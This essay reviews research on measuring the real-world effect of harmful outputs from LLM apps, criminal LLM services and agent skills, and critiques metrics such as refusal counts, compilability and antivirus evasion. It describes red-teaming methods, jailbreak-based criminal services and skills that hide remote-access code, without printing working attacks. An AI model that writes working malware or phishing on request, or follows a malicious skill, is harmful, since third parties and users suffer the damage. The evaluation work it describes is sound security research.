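# Measuring the malicious effect of harmful outputs from LLM-based apps

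## LLM apps, harmful outputs and malicious effects

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text or computer code in reply to a request. Companies and individuals build products on LLMs, and some of these products will write things an attacker could use. These include malware (software that damages a computer or gives someone else control of it), phishing messages (messages that falsely appear to come from a trusted sender, written to get a password or payment), code that copies private data to an outsider, and code that floods a server with traffic until it stops responding.

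Harmful output from an LLM app may not work. The code may crash, and the email may fool nobody. To find out, researchers use the output under controlled conditions, against their own machines or people taking part in a study, and record what happens. The more familiar kinds of evidence are not enough. Safety tests that count refusals stop before anybody uses the answer, and reports on real attacks come after the damage, often with little evidence of how much an AI tool contributed.

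### What an LLM app consists of

An LLM app is a product made from an existing model by adding instructions, files or connections to other services. *LLM App Store Analysis* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes LLM apps from phone apps with an added AI feature. An LLM app depends on the model for nearly everything it does and runs on the host company's computers, whereas a phone app runs mostly on the phone. In one of the paper's examples, customers ask an IKEA app about furniture, and the model answers using product information from the retailer.

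The instructions are ordinary prose that sets out how the model should behave. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, compare them to an app's source code, and define the app as a whole like this:

$$A = (M, K, [S])$$

$M$ is the app's descriptive data, including its name, author, public description and instructions. $K$ is the set of knowledge files that the model can consult when it answers. $S$ is a connected outside service, and it is written in square brackets because many apps don't have one.

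The formula has no term for the model, which the host supplies and can change. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, a help page on the company's custom apps, an app whose model is no longer available switches automatically to a similar current one. A test result therefore applies to an app on a particular date, with the model it used then. Someone who repeats the test a year later may be testing a rather different app under the same name.

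*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) separates the wider class of software that contains a language model from the custom apps that people assemble out of instructions, knowledge bases and plugins. Research on malicious effect has mostly dealt with these assembled products, in three forms: custom apps in stores, criminal services and agent skills.

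An LLM app store is a platform where people publish custom apps and others find them, such as OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe or ByteDance's Coze. Making an app for the GPT Store took no programming, which is partly why so many were made. OpenAI is now retiring these apps. Personal accounts can no longer create or publish them, and the standard retirement date for Enterprise workspaces is 11 December 2026. Some workspaces have a later date, and other plans have separate notices. OpenAI is replacing the apps with plugins, which can bundle skills and connected apps into one package, as its *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains.

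Criminal services sell similar products without the safeguards. *Malla* (Lin, Liao et al., 2024) describes how these services usually work. A provider takes either a commercial model, with prompts that bypass its safeguards, or an openly available model that has none, and puts a website or hosted app in front of it. The provider advertises on underground forums, and buyers pay to request malicious code or phishing emails. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, describes subscriptions and private support channels, and judges that most of these services do not rely on models their sellers built. Sellers do not always admit this. According to Google, the makers of one service, Xanthorox, presented it as an independent model although it relied on commercial ones. A test of a criminal service may therefore be largely a test of another company's model.

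Agent skills are newer and fit the definition less neatly. An agent is a model that can act on a computer through software, for instance by opening files or running commands. A skill is a package that a user installs to extend an agent. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) defines skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources. The agent first loads only each skill's name and description. It loads the full instructions when they seem relevant to a task, and it can run a script without reading the script's text. Online registries distribute skills much as app stores distribute apps. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) lists four registries, which each held between 36,000 and 288,000 skills in May 2026.

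For measuring harm, the main difference between a skill and a store app is where the code runs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that a custom GPT runs on the provider's servers, while a skill's scripts run on the user's machine with the user's permissions. A script can therefore read or delete any file that the user can.

### Who the victim is

Sometimes the user of the app is the attacker, such as a buyer who wants a phishing email from a criminal service or someone who asks a store app for malware. The victims are third parties who have probably never heard of the app. Researchers study this situation by acting as the user, sending requests, and then saving and testing the answers.

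In other cases the attacker is whoever published the app or skill, and the user is the victim. Liu and colleagues open with a skill described as an ordinary calculator, but one of its files opens a connection that gives the publisher control of the user's machine. *SKILLLITE* (2026) lists the theft of credentials and private data, the delivery of malware and unauthorised remote access among the dangers that malicious skills pose to the people who install them. A store app can also harm its user, for instance by passing on more personal data than its privacy policy allows. To measure these effects, the researcher takes the user's role, installs the skill on a monitored machine, gives the agent some ordinary work and watches what happens.

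An attacker who wants malware has to ask the app for it, and the app can refuse. But the person with the calculator skill asks only for a sum, which no safeguard should block, and the malicious part is already in the package. Liu and colleagues distinguish attacks in a skill's scripts from attacks in its written instructions. The model's judgement may still matter for written instructions, because they have no effect if the agent ignores them, whereas a malicious script only has to run.

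A program that copies saved passwords out of a browser does the same thing whether a user asked an app to write it or a publisher hid it in a skill. But the studies' percentages for the two situations are not comparable, because they are percentages of different things. When the user is the attacker, the natural measure is the share of requests that produce a working attack. When the user is the victim, it is the share of available packages that contain one. A low share of malicious packages could still be serious if many people installed them, and a high share of successful requests could matter little if hardly anyone with bad intentions used the app.

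### From request to harm

Where the user is the attacker, four things have to happen between the request and somebody's loss:

1. The app answers the request instead of refusing it.
2. The answer is a working artefact: code that runs, or a message that is complete and believable.
3. When researchers use the artefact in a test, it has the intended effect on a machine, a network or a person.
4. Outside the test, an attacker uses it, and a real person or organisation suffers for it.

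A *harmful output* is text or code from an LLM app that would help an attack if it worked. An app can produce a harmful output at the first step even if that output turns out to be useless. The *malicious effect*, which is the third step, is what the output does to a machine, a network or a person under test. *Harm* is the damage to people outside the test. Ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owner must pay for the key, can have its entire malicious effect without harming anybody if it runs on an isolated computer full of dummy files.

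An app that refuses to write a phishing email aimed at a company's staff may comply when asked again. In the version of their study published in 2025, Hou and colleagues therefore put a refused request to the app up to three times. Repeating requests can make a large difference to the result. If an app refused half of all attempts, and each attempt were independent, three attempts would get an answer in seven cases out of eight.

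An app that does answer may still write nothing useful. It might return general remarks about phishing, a template with a blank for the company's name, or a message in a tone no employer would use with its staff. An email meant to collect passwords also needs a web page behind its link, and a good email is no evidence that anyone has built one.

A complete and believable email then has to reach someone and persuade them. A spam filter may block it, or the recipient may delete it unread or ask a colleague whether it is genuine.

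In a test of phishing emails, researchers can report a click-through rate, the share of recipients who pressed the link. For harm to follow, a real victim would also have to type in a password, the account would have to accept it without a second check (such as a code sent to a phone), and the attacker would have to do some damage before the company noticed. An attacker who could have written an equally good email without the app gains a little time and not much else. The extra success that an AI tool brings, over the means an attacker already had, is called *uplift*. A click-through rate alone doesn't measure uplift, so researchers would need a comparison, for example with emails that people wrote unaided.

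Counting refusals measures only the first of the four steps. The count does have some value. A refusal ends the chain, so for a given set of requests the share that the app answers is a ceiling on the share that could lead to harm. But the ceiling may be far above the true figure, because the share of requests that end in an observed effect is a product of three terms:

$$P(\text{effect}) = P(\text{answer}) \times P(\text{works} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{effect} \mid \text{works})$$

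The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the share of answers that work, and the third is the share of working artefacts that have the intended effect. A refusal count gives only the first term.

Refusal rates can even rank apps in the wrong order. Suppose two apps each receive 100 requests for a phishing email. The first answers all 100, but only 10 of its emails are usable. The second refuses 60 requests and writes 40 usable emails. The second app looks much safer by refusal rate, but it gives the attacker four times as many usable emails.

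Researchers can go further by checking the answer itself, for example by testing whether code compiles or asking readers whether an email looks genuine. These checks are *proxy measures*, which stand in for an effect that nobody has yet observed. Hou and colleagues used several, and separately scored the effect they saw in tests. Liu and colleagues' study of skills gives a good reason to observe the effect as well. A program that reads the settings stored on a computer may be loading its own configuration or collecting somebody's passwords, and researchers cannot always tell which by inspecting the code. It helps to run the program and see where the data goes.

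### Where researchers watch for the effect

The test setting depends on what the output is supposed to do.

- For malware, researchers use a *sandbox*, an isolated and monitored computer on which they run the code and record its behaviour, such as the files it changes and the connections it opens.
- For phishing, they send the message to test recipients, who may be people in a study or accounts that the researchers control, and count how many fall for it.
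- For data theft, they run a *mock server* in place of the one to which an attacker would send stolen data, and check whether anything arrives there.
- For attacks that overload servers, they direct the traffic at a test server of their own and measure how far its performance drops.

Some of this equipment is also useful when the user is the victim. Researchers can install a suspect skill in a sandbox, plant *decoy credentials* (fake passwords or keys that are harmless if stolen), and watch whether the skill sends them out. Tests on people are the hardest to repeat. Researchers can reset a computer and run the same code again, but a person who has seen one test message may well be warier of the next.

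## The app-store study that scored malicious effect

Hou and colleagues used all of these settings in one study. They took apps from public stores, asked them in plain language for attack material, ran or sent the output, and scored its effect from 0 to 1. They call this score Malicious Effect Evaluation (MEE). The study appeared as a preprint in July 2024 and in revised form at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, with the same MEE scores. Other parts of the study cover misleading app descriptions and offensive instructions, and don't involve using any output.

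### From 786,036 apps to 616

Over five months the team gathered descriptive data on 786,036 apps from six stores: the GPT Store, FlowGPT, Poe, Coze, Cici and Character.AI. The GPT Store supplied 84% of them. An app's instructions are the best guide to what it is built to do, but publishers often keep them private, and the team obtained them for only 57,317 apps, about 7% of the total. It had instructions for 73% of the FlowGPT apps but only 3% of the GPT Store apps and none of the Cici apps.

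Two automatic detectors then screened the apps. The first, a small language model from Meta called Llama 3 8B, scored each app's instructions from 0 to 1 in 14 categories such as violence, sexual content and extremism. The team flagged an app if its scores added up to at least 0.6. The second detector searched for 31,783 terms in eight languages and flagged an app if it found two or more. Both detectors flagged 15,996 apps, and at least one of them flagged 31,494. The team used the larger group as its pool for the attack tests.

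Neither detector was specific to cybercrime. The listed words that appeared most often included "violent", "intimate" and "explicit", and the list also contained "love". Much of the pool was probably sexual or violent role-play, which has little to do with malware. So the researchers searched the 31,494 apps for 232 keywords related to five kinds of attack, tested the apps that matched, and judged 616 able to carry out at least one of the attacks.

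| Stage of selection | Apps |
|---|---|
| Collected from six stores | 786,036 |
| Instructions available | 57,317 |
| At least one detector raised a flag | 31,494 |
| Matched an attack keyword, so went on to testing | not reported |
| Judged able to carry out malicious behaviour | 616 |

Without the number of apps that matched a keyword, we can't calculate what share of the tested apps produced something that worked. The 616 that did would be 88% of the tested apps if 700 matched, but only about 6% if 10,000 matched. The 1.96% that Hou and colleagues report is 616 as a share of the 31,494 flagged apps, most of which they may never have tested. They also tested no apps that both detectors had passed, so the study doesn't show whether an ordinary recipe app would have written the same phishing email.

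The reported shares for individual stores are 1.65% for the GPT Store, 1.87% for FlowGPT, 2.60% for Poe, 3.68% for Character.AI, and zero for Coze and Cici. According to a note under the figures, these are shares of all the apps collected from each store. That can't be right for the 616 apps, because 1.65% of the 663,119 GPT Store apps would be almost 11,000. The percentages make more sense as shares of each store's flagged apps. Coze's zero is very weak evidence of safety, since the team had instructions for just 1,491 of its 51,918 apps.

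The two versions of the paper describe the same 616 apps differently. In the 2024 preprint, Hou and colleagues call them apps with "exploitable vulnerabilities". They describe such apps as typically well-intentioned but flawed, although they include deliberately malicious apps under the same label. In the 2025 version, they call the 616 "LLM apps with backdoors" and define these as apps intentionally designed with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

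The test can't distinguish between these descriptions because it records only what an app writes on request, not what its publisher intended. An app's instructions sometimes reveal the intention. One FlowGPT app had a public description that was little more than a greeting, but its instructions were to accept dangerous requests, including requests for ransomware. Hou and colleagues don't report how many of the 616 apps were like this, so the count shows only that they all did something harmful when asked plainly.

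To see what a malicious publisher could do, the researchers also built two apps, a task manager and a note-taking tool, and put lists of phishing websites in their knowledge files. The GPT Store and FlowGPT both hosted the apps. This was a test of the stores' review processes and has no MEE score.

### The requests and the five scores

The five behaviours were malware generation, phishing, data exfiltration (copying private data to an outsider), denial of service (overloading a server until it stops responding) and spreading disinformation. The team wrote five prompts for each behaviour and tried each prompt up to three times, so an app that refused everything received 75 requests.

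These were ordinary prompts; the researchers deliberately avoided jailbreaks, which are designed to get round a model's safeguards. They sent some of the prompts to apps presented as cyber defence experts, to find out whether such apps would use their knowledge to help an attacker.

Each behaviour then received four of the following five scores, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Correct response rate (CRR)** is the share of prompts to which the app responds correctly, for instance with a complete program or a complete email.
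- **Format compliance (FC)** is, for code, how well it follows the usual conventions of its programming language. For emails, web pages and posts, it is whether the layout looks legitimate.
- **Code correctness (CC)** is how free the code is from errors that automatic checkers can find without running it. The team used it for malware, exfiltration and denial of service.
- **Content authenticity (CA)** takes the place of code correctness for phishing and disinformation. Three volunteers rated how genuine the content seemed, and the team also scanned the links in phishing emails and looked up disinformation on fact-checking sites.
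- **Malicious Effect Evaluation (MEE)** is the impact that the team observed when it used the output.

CRR belongs to the first step in the chain from request to harm. FC, CC and CA are proxies for the second step, and only MEE depends on whether anything actually happens.

The researchers observed malware by running it in the Cuckoo sandbox. They sent phishing messages to test accounts and estimated how often the deception succeeded, without compromising any real account. To test exfiltration, they set up a mock server and recorded the network traffic with Wireshark. They directed denial-of-service code at a server they controlled and monitored the server's load, network use and logs.

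Disinformation was the exception, because no machine can show whether a false claim has deceived anyone. The team posted the apps' output on social media accounts it controlled, monitored engagement, and used fact-checking services to confirm that the posts were false. Engagement is a rather poor measure of deception, because people may comment on a false post to correct it, or believe it and scroll past. Hou and colleagues also don't say whether anyone outside the team could see the posts. If nobody could, it is unclear what the engagement figures would mean.

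### Ten apps in detail

The paper has full scores for ten apps, which the researchers picked at random from the 616 and identify only by initials. The format of the app identifiers in the preprint suggests that the first four came from the GPT Store and the other six from FlowGPT. These are the malware and phishing scores that Hou and colleagues report, leaving out format compliance:

| App | Malware CRR | Phishing CRR | Malware CC | Phishing CA | Malware MEE | Phishing MEE |
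|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTG | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| ACA | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| CNG | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| ASPA | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| DMM | 0.57 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| HAMG | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| BRW | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| TOCB | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
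| STAMCB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| STCWB | 0.18 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ASPA's results show most clearly that clean code is neither sufficient nor necessary for a malicious effect. Its malware scored 0.80 for code correctness and 0.00 for effect, so most of the code was clean but none of it did anything harmful in the sandbox. Its denial-of-service code scored lower for correctness, at 0.60, but 1.00 for effect.

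This isn't very surprising given what the checkers look for. One, for example, reports variables that a program defines but never uses. A program can run well with unused variables, and having none doesn't make it useful to an attacker. The test might also partly explain the zero for malware, since a program that needs a file or library missing from the sandbox will stop before it does any damage.

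TOCB and STAMCB show how little the response rate can reveal by itself. Both have a malware CRR of 1.00. STAMCB's programs scored 0.80 for effect. TOCB scored zero on everything after the response rate, so an attacker would have got nothing usable from it. A study that counted refusals would have ranked the two apps as equally dangerous. (It is also unclear why TOCB's answers counted as correct responses in the first place, given that the definition asks for something like a complete program.)

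The proxy has a different problem in the phishing columns, where it hardly varies. Eight of the ten apps scored 1.00 for content authenticity, but their effect scores range from 0.00 to 1.00. If the volunteers found nearly everything authentic, their ratings can't help anyone pick out the emails that will deceive a recipient. DMM is the extreme case, with 1.00 for authenticity and 0.00 for effect, though it seems to have written only one email.

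### What the numbers seem to count

The table includes response rates of 0.08, 0.18, 0.33 and 0.57, even though a share of five prompts must be a multiple of 0.2. Hou and colleagues don't explain this, but the values make sense if they divided successes by attempts, counting every repeat of a refused prompt.

Suppose an app answers $k$ of the five prompts at the first attempt and refuses each of the others three times. Then

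$$\text{CRR} = \frac{k}{k + 3(5-k)} = \frac{k}{15 - 2k}$$

For $k$ from 1 to 5 this comes to 0.08, 0.18, 0.33, 0.57 and 1.00. So 0.57 is four successes in seven attempts, with four prompts answered on the first attempt and one refused three times. The only other non-zero values in the ten-app results are 0.50 and 0.83. Both are possible if an app answers some prompts on a repeat; for example, five successes in six attempts gives 0.83. This interpretation is an inference from the numbers, and it conflicts with the paper's definition of CRR as a proportion of prompts. But it accounts for every response rate reported for the ten apps, across all five behaviours.

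If it is right, the response rates look lower than they should. A reader would take 0.57 to mean that the app complied a little over half the time, when it answered four of the five prompts. A rate of 0.33 means three of the five, and 0.18 means two. An attacker can ask again in a few seconds, so the share of prompts that eventually get an answer is probably more useful.

MEE is harder to interpret. Many of the values look like the share of answered prompts whose output worked, although the definition mentions "impact", which suggests a scale of severity with 1.00 for the most destructive result. DMM and HAMG each seem to have answered four malware prompts, and each has a malware MEE of 0.75, or three out of four. BRW and STAMCB answered all five and score 0.80, or four out of five. CNG seems to have written three phishing emails, and on that reading its score of 0.33 would mean that one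 of them deceived somebody.

On this reading, MEE doesn't measure severity. A program that deletes one file and one that encrypts a whole disk would each count as one success.

The fit isn't complete. Scores of 0 and 1 would fit almost any rule, so the informative cells are the 21 MEE values in between, counting all five behaviours. Thirteen of them match the share of answered prompts and eight don't:

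- RTG accounts for four of the exceptions. It seems to have answered all five prompts for malware, phishing, exfiltration and denial of service, so its scores should be fifths. Its malware score is 0.71 and its phishing score 0.67, and the other two aren't fifths either.
- BRW seems to have written four phishing emails, which would allow 0.50 or 0.75 but not 0.60. It answered all five disinformation prompts and scored 0.75.
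- CNG scored 0.80 for disinformation after answering four prompts.
- DMM scored 0.90 for disinformation after answering two.

A share of two posts can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, not 0.90, so the team probably used a graded measure for disinformation, perhaps based on engagement. Some of the format and correctness scores don't match simple shares either. ACA seems to have answered two malware prompts, but its code correctness is 0.25. Either the checkers' results are averages of marks finer than pass or fail, or some answers contained several programs.

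The difference between the two readings affects how apps compare. STCWB has the highest malware MEE of the ten, at 1.00, ahead of STAMCB at 0.80. But STCWB seems to have answered only two malware prompts, and STAMCB answered all five. Multiplying the share answered by the share that worked, as in the chain from request to harm, gives

$$\text{STCWB: } \tfrac{2}{5} \times 1.00 = 0.40 \qquad \text{STAMCB: } 1 \times 0.80 = 0.80$$

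STAMCB would then supply twice as many working programs for the same five requests, even though its MEE is lower. Ranking apps by danger requires both numbers, with the response rate converted back into a share of prompts.

Five prompts per behaviour is also a very small sample, so a single program changes the score by 0.20. If the prompts were a random draw from all possible malware requests, four successes out of five would give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 28% to over 99%. The gaps between most of the apps in the table are well within that range.

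### Gaps in the reporting

Hou and colleagues report 198 apps for malware, 28 for phishing, 47 for exfiltration, 172 for denial of service and 171 for disinformation. These add up to exactly 616, so each app apparently counts once. But nine of the ten sampled apps have effect scores above zero for at least two behaviours, and STAMCB does for all five. If the team had counted each app under every behaviour it could perform, the total would be far above 616.

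The phishing count is the most misleading. Nine of the ten sampled apps have a phishing MEE above zero, but if only 28 of the 616 apps could produce a working phishing email, a random sample of ten would contain fewer than one such app on average. The most likely explanation is that the team put each app under a single heading, possibly according to the keyword that brought it into the test. If so, the 28 doesn't show how many apps could help with phishing. This too is a guess, because the paper has no rule for assigning apps to headings.

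For each behaviour, Hou and colleagues describe in about a sentence how they observed the effect. They give no formula for turning the observations into an MEE score and no minimum score for inclusion in the 616. For malware, they don't say which actions recorded in the sandbox counted as malicious. Many harmless programs routinely open network connections, so the choice of actions could change the scores considerably.

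Of the tests that matter most, the phishing test is the least documented. The paper doesn't report the number of test accounts or who, if anyone, read the messages. It also doesn't define deception, which could mean opening an email, clicking a link or entering a password. Four apps have a phishing MEE of 1.00. This might mean that every recipient fell for every email, which would be a remarkable result. It might instead mean that a team member looked at each email and judged that it would work, which would be closer to a proxy measure.

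The study also has no comparison condition, the obvious one being to send the same prompts to the underlying model without an app. Hou and colleagues recognise that apps can be misused because the model beneath them has weak safeguards, but they treat this as a broader issue and leave it aside. Without this comparison, it is difficult to blame the apps. If the plain chatbot would have written the same email, the publisher contributed nothing, and removing the app from the store would do little to hinder an attacker.

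The table offers a hint that apps matter. The four that seem to come from the GPT Store would all have run on OpenAI's models, yet their malware response rates range from 0.00 for CNG to 1.00 for RTG. Different instructions or changes in the model between tests could explain this spread, and with only five prompts, some of it may be chance.

The team reported 2,587 potentially problematic apps to the GPT Store, which had removed 1,643 of them by the time the team submitted the paper. Most of the reported apps can't have been among the 616, and the paper doesn't say how many of the apps with measured effects were removed.

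### A later test of popular apps, and the stores since

In *Beyond Jailbreak*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) chose the 50 most popular apps on each of four platforms (the GPT Store, Coze, Poe and Baidu's AgentBuilder) rather than searching for suspicious ones. One app was no longer available, which left 199. Their evaluation framework, LLMApp-Eval, mainly tests whether an app will do things its developer didn't intend, such as writing code when it was built to translate.

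The researchers found that 144 of the 199 apps could perform tasks from at least 15 of 20 categories of use. When they sent malicious requests reworded with known jailbreak techniques, 178 apps completed at least one. When asked plainly, 17 apps (8.5%) carried out a malicious task, which is the result most comparable to the earlier study's. As in that study, an app counted as refusing only if it refused three times.

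GPT-4o judged from the text of each answer whether the app had completed the task, and volunteers agreed with 283 of 300 judgements. The researchers didn't run any resulting code or send any messages, so the numbers above don't measure malicious effect. The 17 apps are therefore comparable to apps with a response rate above zero, and some might have scored zero on MEE, as TOCB did for malware.

Thirteen of the 17 apps were on Coze and four were on Poe, with none on the GPT Store or AgentBuilder. Hou and colleagues had reported no such apps on Coze in the earlier study, so their result almost certainly reflects the missing instructions. They did find apps on the GPT Store that complied with plain requests, while the later team found none among the store's 50 most popular. Those results are compatible, since apps that turn up in a keyword search for attacks are unlikely to be among a store's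 most popular. The studies also used different prompts at different times.

Zhang and colleagues also provide some of the comparison that the earlier study lacked. They suspected that certain rules in the 17 apps' instructions were unintentionally weakening the model's safeguards, and confirmed with their own apps that this can happen. In another experiment, they built pairs of apps on each platform, one with loose instructions and one with explicit limits on what the app should do. The apps with limits performed 5.3% to 80% fewer out-of-scope tasks, depending on the platform and model. Those tasks were mostly harmless, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about malware. Still, it makes it more believable that a publisher's instructions explain part of the difference between CNG and RTG.

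OpenAI is retiring its custom GPTs, so repeating the MEE tests on the same apps is becoming impossible. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, a GPT that has moved to a plugin stays usable until its retirement date but can no longer be changed, and people who could use a public GPT may not have access to its replacement plugin.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to sell the platform as a going concern and would otherwise wind it down.

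## Compilation checks, detector scans and human ratings

Most researchers who study harmful output never run the code or send the message, and instead rely on proxy measures such as compilation checks, antivirus scans and volunteers' ratings. These are easy and safe enough to apply to thousands of outputs. One of the store apps produced malware that passed antivirus scans but was harmless, which suggests that an output can do well on all of these measures and still be useless to an attacker.

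Lin and colleagues offer the best evidence on this, because they scored the output of criminal services with proxies and then tested some of it more strictly. The services ran on models from 2023 or earlier, such as GPT-3.5, and only four of the nine that the team scored were still accessible in March 2024. Three of the others had stopped working because OpenAI withdrew the models they used. The scores therefore don't show what a criminal can buy today, but the weaknesses they reveal in the measures apply equally to newer models.

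### How the Malla study scored output

The team searched nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 14 services for sale. It obtained nine of them, two as free samples and seven by paying. It also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, so the results exclude all three, including two of the most notorious services. Alongside the services, it tested 198 apps on Poe and FlowGPT.

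Lin and colleagues tested the services with 31 requests taken from the sellers' own advertisements: 21 for malicious code in Python or C/C++, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. They submitted each request to each service three times. Sellers presumably advertise the requests that their products handle well, so the scores may overstate how well the products perform in general.

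There were four kinds of measure:

- **Format compliance** is the share of responses that contain the right sort of thing, such as a block of code or something laid out like an email. A text-matching program checked this.
- **Compilability** is the share of responses whose code passes a syntax check and compiles, which means that standard software can translate it into a form a computer can run. The equivalent for websites is **validity**: the page's code has to pass a syntax check and load in a browser.
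- **Readability** applies to emails. It is the share of responses that have the right format and score 12 or lower on the Gunning Fog Index.
- **Evasiveness** is the share of responses that pass every earlier check and also go undetected. The team scanned code and websites with VirusTotal, a service that runs a file or link past more than 70 security products, and emails with a spam filter called OOPSpam.

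The Gunning Fog Index estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs to follow a text:

$$\text{Fog} = 0.4\left(\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 100 \times \frac{\text{complex words}}{\text{words}}\right)$$

Complex words are roughly those with three or more syllables. An email with 15 words per sentence and one complex word in every ten scores $0.4 \times (15 + 10) = 10$, which passes. The score doesn't depend on what the email is about, so a plainly written message that would fool nobody can do as well as a convincing one.

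All four measures have the same denominator, the total number of responses of that type, so evasiveness can never be higher than compilability, validity or readability. The share of finished malware that escapes detection is evasiveness divided by compilability, not evasiveness alone. For Evil-GPT's code, that share is 0.52 / 0.57, or about 91%.

These are the scores of the nine services, leaving out format compliance:

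| Service | Code compiles | Code evasive | Email readable | Email evasive | Website valid | Website evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DarkGPT | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Evil-GPT | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| WolfGPT | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| CodeGPT | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
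| BadGPT | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| FreedomGPT | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MakerGPT | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| XXXGPT | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

For code and websites, VirusTotal flagged so little that the evasive column nearly matches the column before it and adds hardly any information beyond whether the code compiled. The two columns differ more for emails. DarkGPT's were readable 87% of the time, but only 13% of its responses also got past the spam filter. The filter checked the text without a sender's address or a sending server, which ordinary mail filters also consider, so neither figure shows how many of the emails would have reached an inbox.

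Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did worse on code and emails than Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

The apps on Poe and FlowGPT had average compilability scores of 0.26 and 0.30, similar to the weaker services. These averages are hard to interpret because the team had already used proxies to choose the apps. The team started with 571 suspicious apps and kept only those that gave at least one "valid" response, meaning malicious content that compiled, loaded or was readable, so the averages exclude apps that gave none. The count of 198 malicious apps depends on the same proxies, just as the count of 616 apps in the later store study depended on that team's tests.

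### Code that passed the checks and did nothing

Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read 30 programs and 30 phishing websites that had passed every check, including the VirusTotal scan. Four of the programs weren't malicious and did things like read in text and print it out again. Three of the websites weren't malicious either; one type was a personal page with little on it.

That is an error rate of 13% for code and 10% for websites, though with samples of 30 the true rates could be anywhere from a few percent to about 30%. The review is also a fairly generous test because the professionals judged what each program was meant to do, and a program meant to steal passwords may not succeed.

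The researchers came closer to observing an effect with *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a specific flaw in a piece of software. They asked the nine services for exploits against two known flaws in a call-centre system, installed the vulnerable version on their own computer, and ran the 22 programs that compiled. None of them worked, since none changed the system's database or revealed any of its data.

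Only five of the 22 programs contained an attack of the right type. Eight printed a description of the flaw, eight fetched a web page about it, and two targeted another kind of flaw. (These add up to 23, so one program may have been counted twice.) All 22 had passed the compilation check, so a reader who took "compiles" to mean "works" would have expected 22 successes. There were none, although with only 22 programs, that result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 15%.

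The team then tried 39 compilable exploits, including 17 written for a flaw in a device it didn't have, on WebGoat, a deliberately insecure training platform where students practise attacks. Seven succeeded, with the researchers entering the attacks into the platform's pages by hand. Lin and colleagues conclude that some services could write basic attacks of a general type but couldn't fit them to a specific target. That seems right, but the results also depend heavily on the target. The services' exploits had a success rate of 0% on real software and 18% on software designed to be broken into, so neither figure can be treated as their general success rate.

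All seven successes came from XXXGPT and BadGPT. XXXGPT has the lowest compilability score in the table and BadGPT is sixth, while the two highest scorers, EscapeGPT and DarkGPT, had no successes. Seven successes on an easy target are too few to support a new ranking, but they are enough to cast doubt on the compilability ranking.

Compilation is a weak test. Compiling a Python program does little more than check its syntax, so a program that calls a nonexistent function will compile and then crash when it reaches that line. The test can also be too strict, because a missing bracket makes a program fail even if a buyer who knows some programming could fix it in seconds or ask the service to. The compilation rate therefore probably overstates what a novice could do with the output and may understate what an experienced attacker could do.

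Other proxies for code have similar problems. One common method scores how much of a generated program's text matches a real piece of malware. Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, use this as the first of three stages, then check syntax and coding style, and finally run the program. They include the last stage because a script can closely resemble known malware and fail because of one small mistake, while a script with unusual wording can score badly on similarity and do exactly what the attacker wanted. They also apply the syntax and style checks to real malware. Without that baseline, a style warning could easily be mistaken for a sign of failure, when working malware may get the same warning.

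A checklist of features is an even less direct measure of effect. In tests from August 2024, Çetin, Birinci and colleagues, in *Exploring the Cybercrime Potential of LLMs*, had two reviewers check phishing emails for four features: a generic greeting, a clickable link button, urgent language and an appeal to the fear of losing something. For keyloggers, which secretly record what a person types, they noted which components the code included. These checks improve on counting refusals because they show whether a model has complied in substance or just written something vague. But the email checklist measures resemblance to stereotypical phishing. A generic greeting, for example, is typical of mass phishing but is also something people learn to be suspicious of.

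### What an antivirus scan measures

The evasiveness score counts an undetected program as a success for the attacker, even if the program is harmless. Antivirus software is supposed to ignore harmless programs, so a broken or pointless one is very likely to go undetected. Some of the harmless programs in the Malla review merely printed a description of a flaw, and they would presumably have counted as evasive malware if they had been scored the same way.

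Low detection has the opposite meaning in *MalGEN* (2025), a testbed for malware-like programs written by language models. On average, between 3.8% and 7.1% of VirusTotal's engines (the individual antivirus products it runs) flagged a sample, depending on the model that wrote it. *MalGEN* warns that low detection doesn't make the samples benign, since separate analysis had linked many of them to several stages of an attack. New malware and a program that does nothing would both be expected to trigger few detections, so the scan can't distinguish between them.

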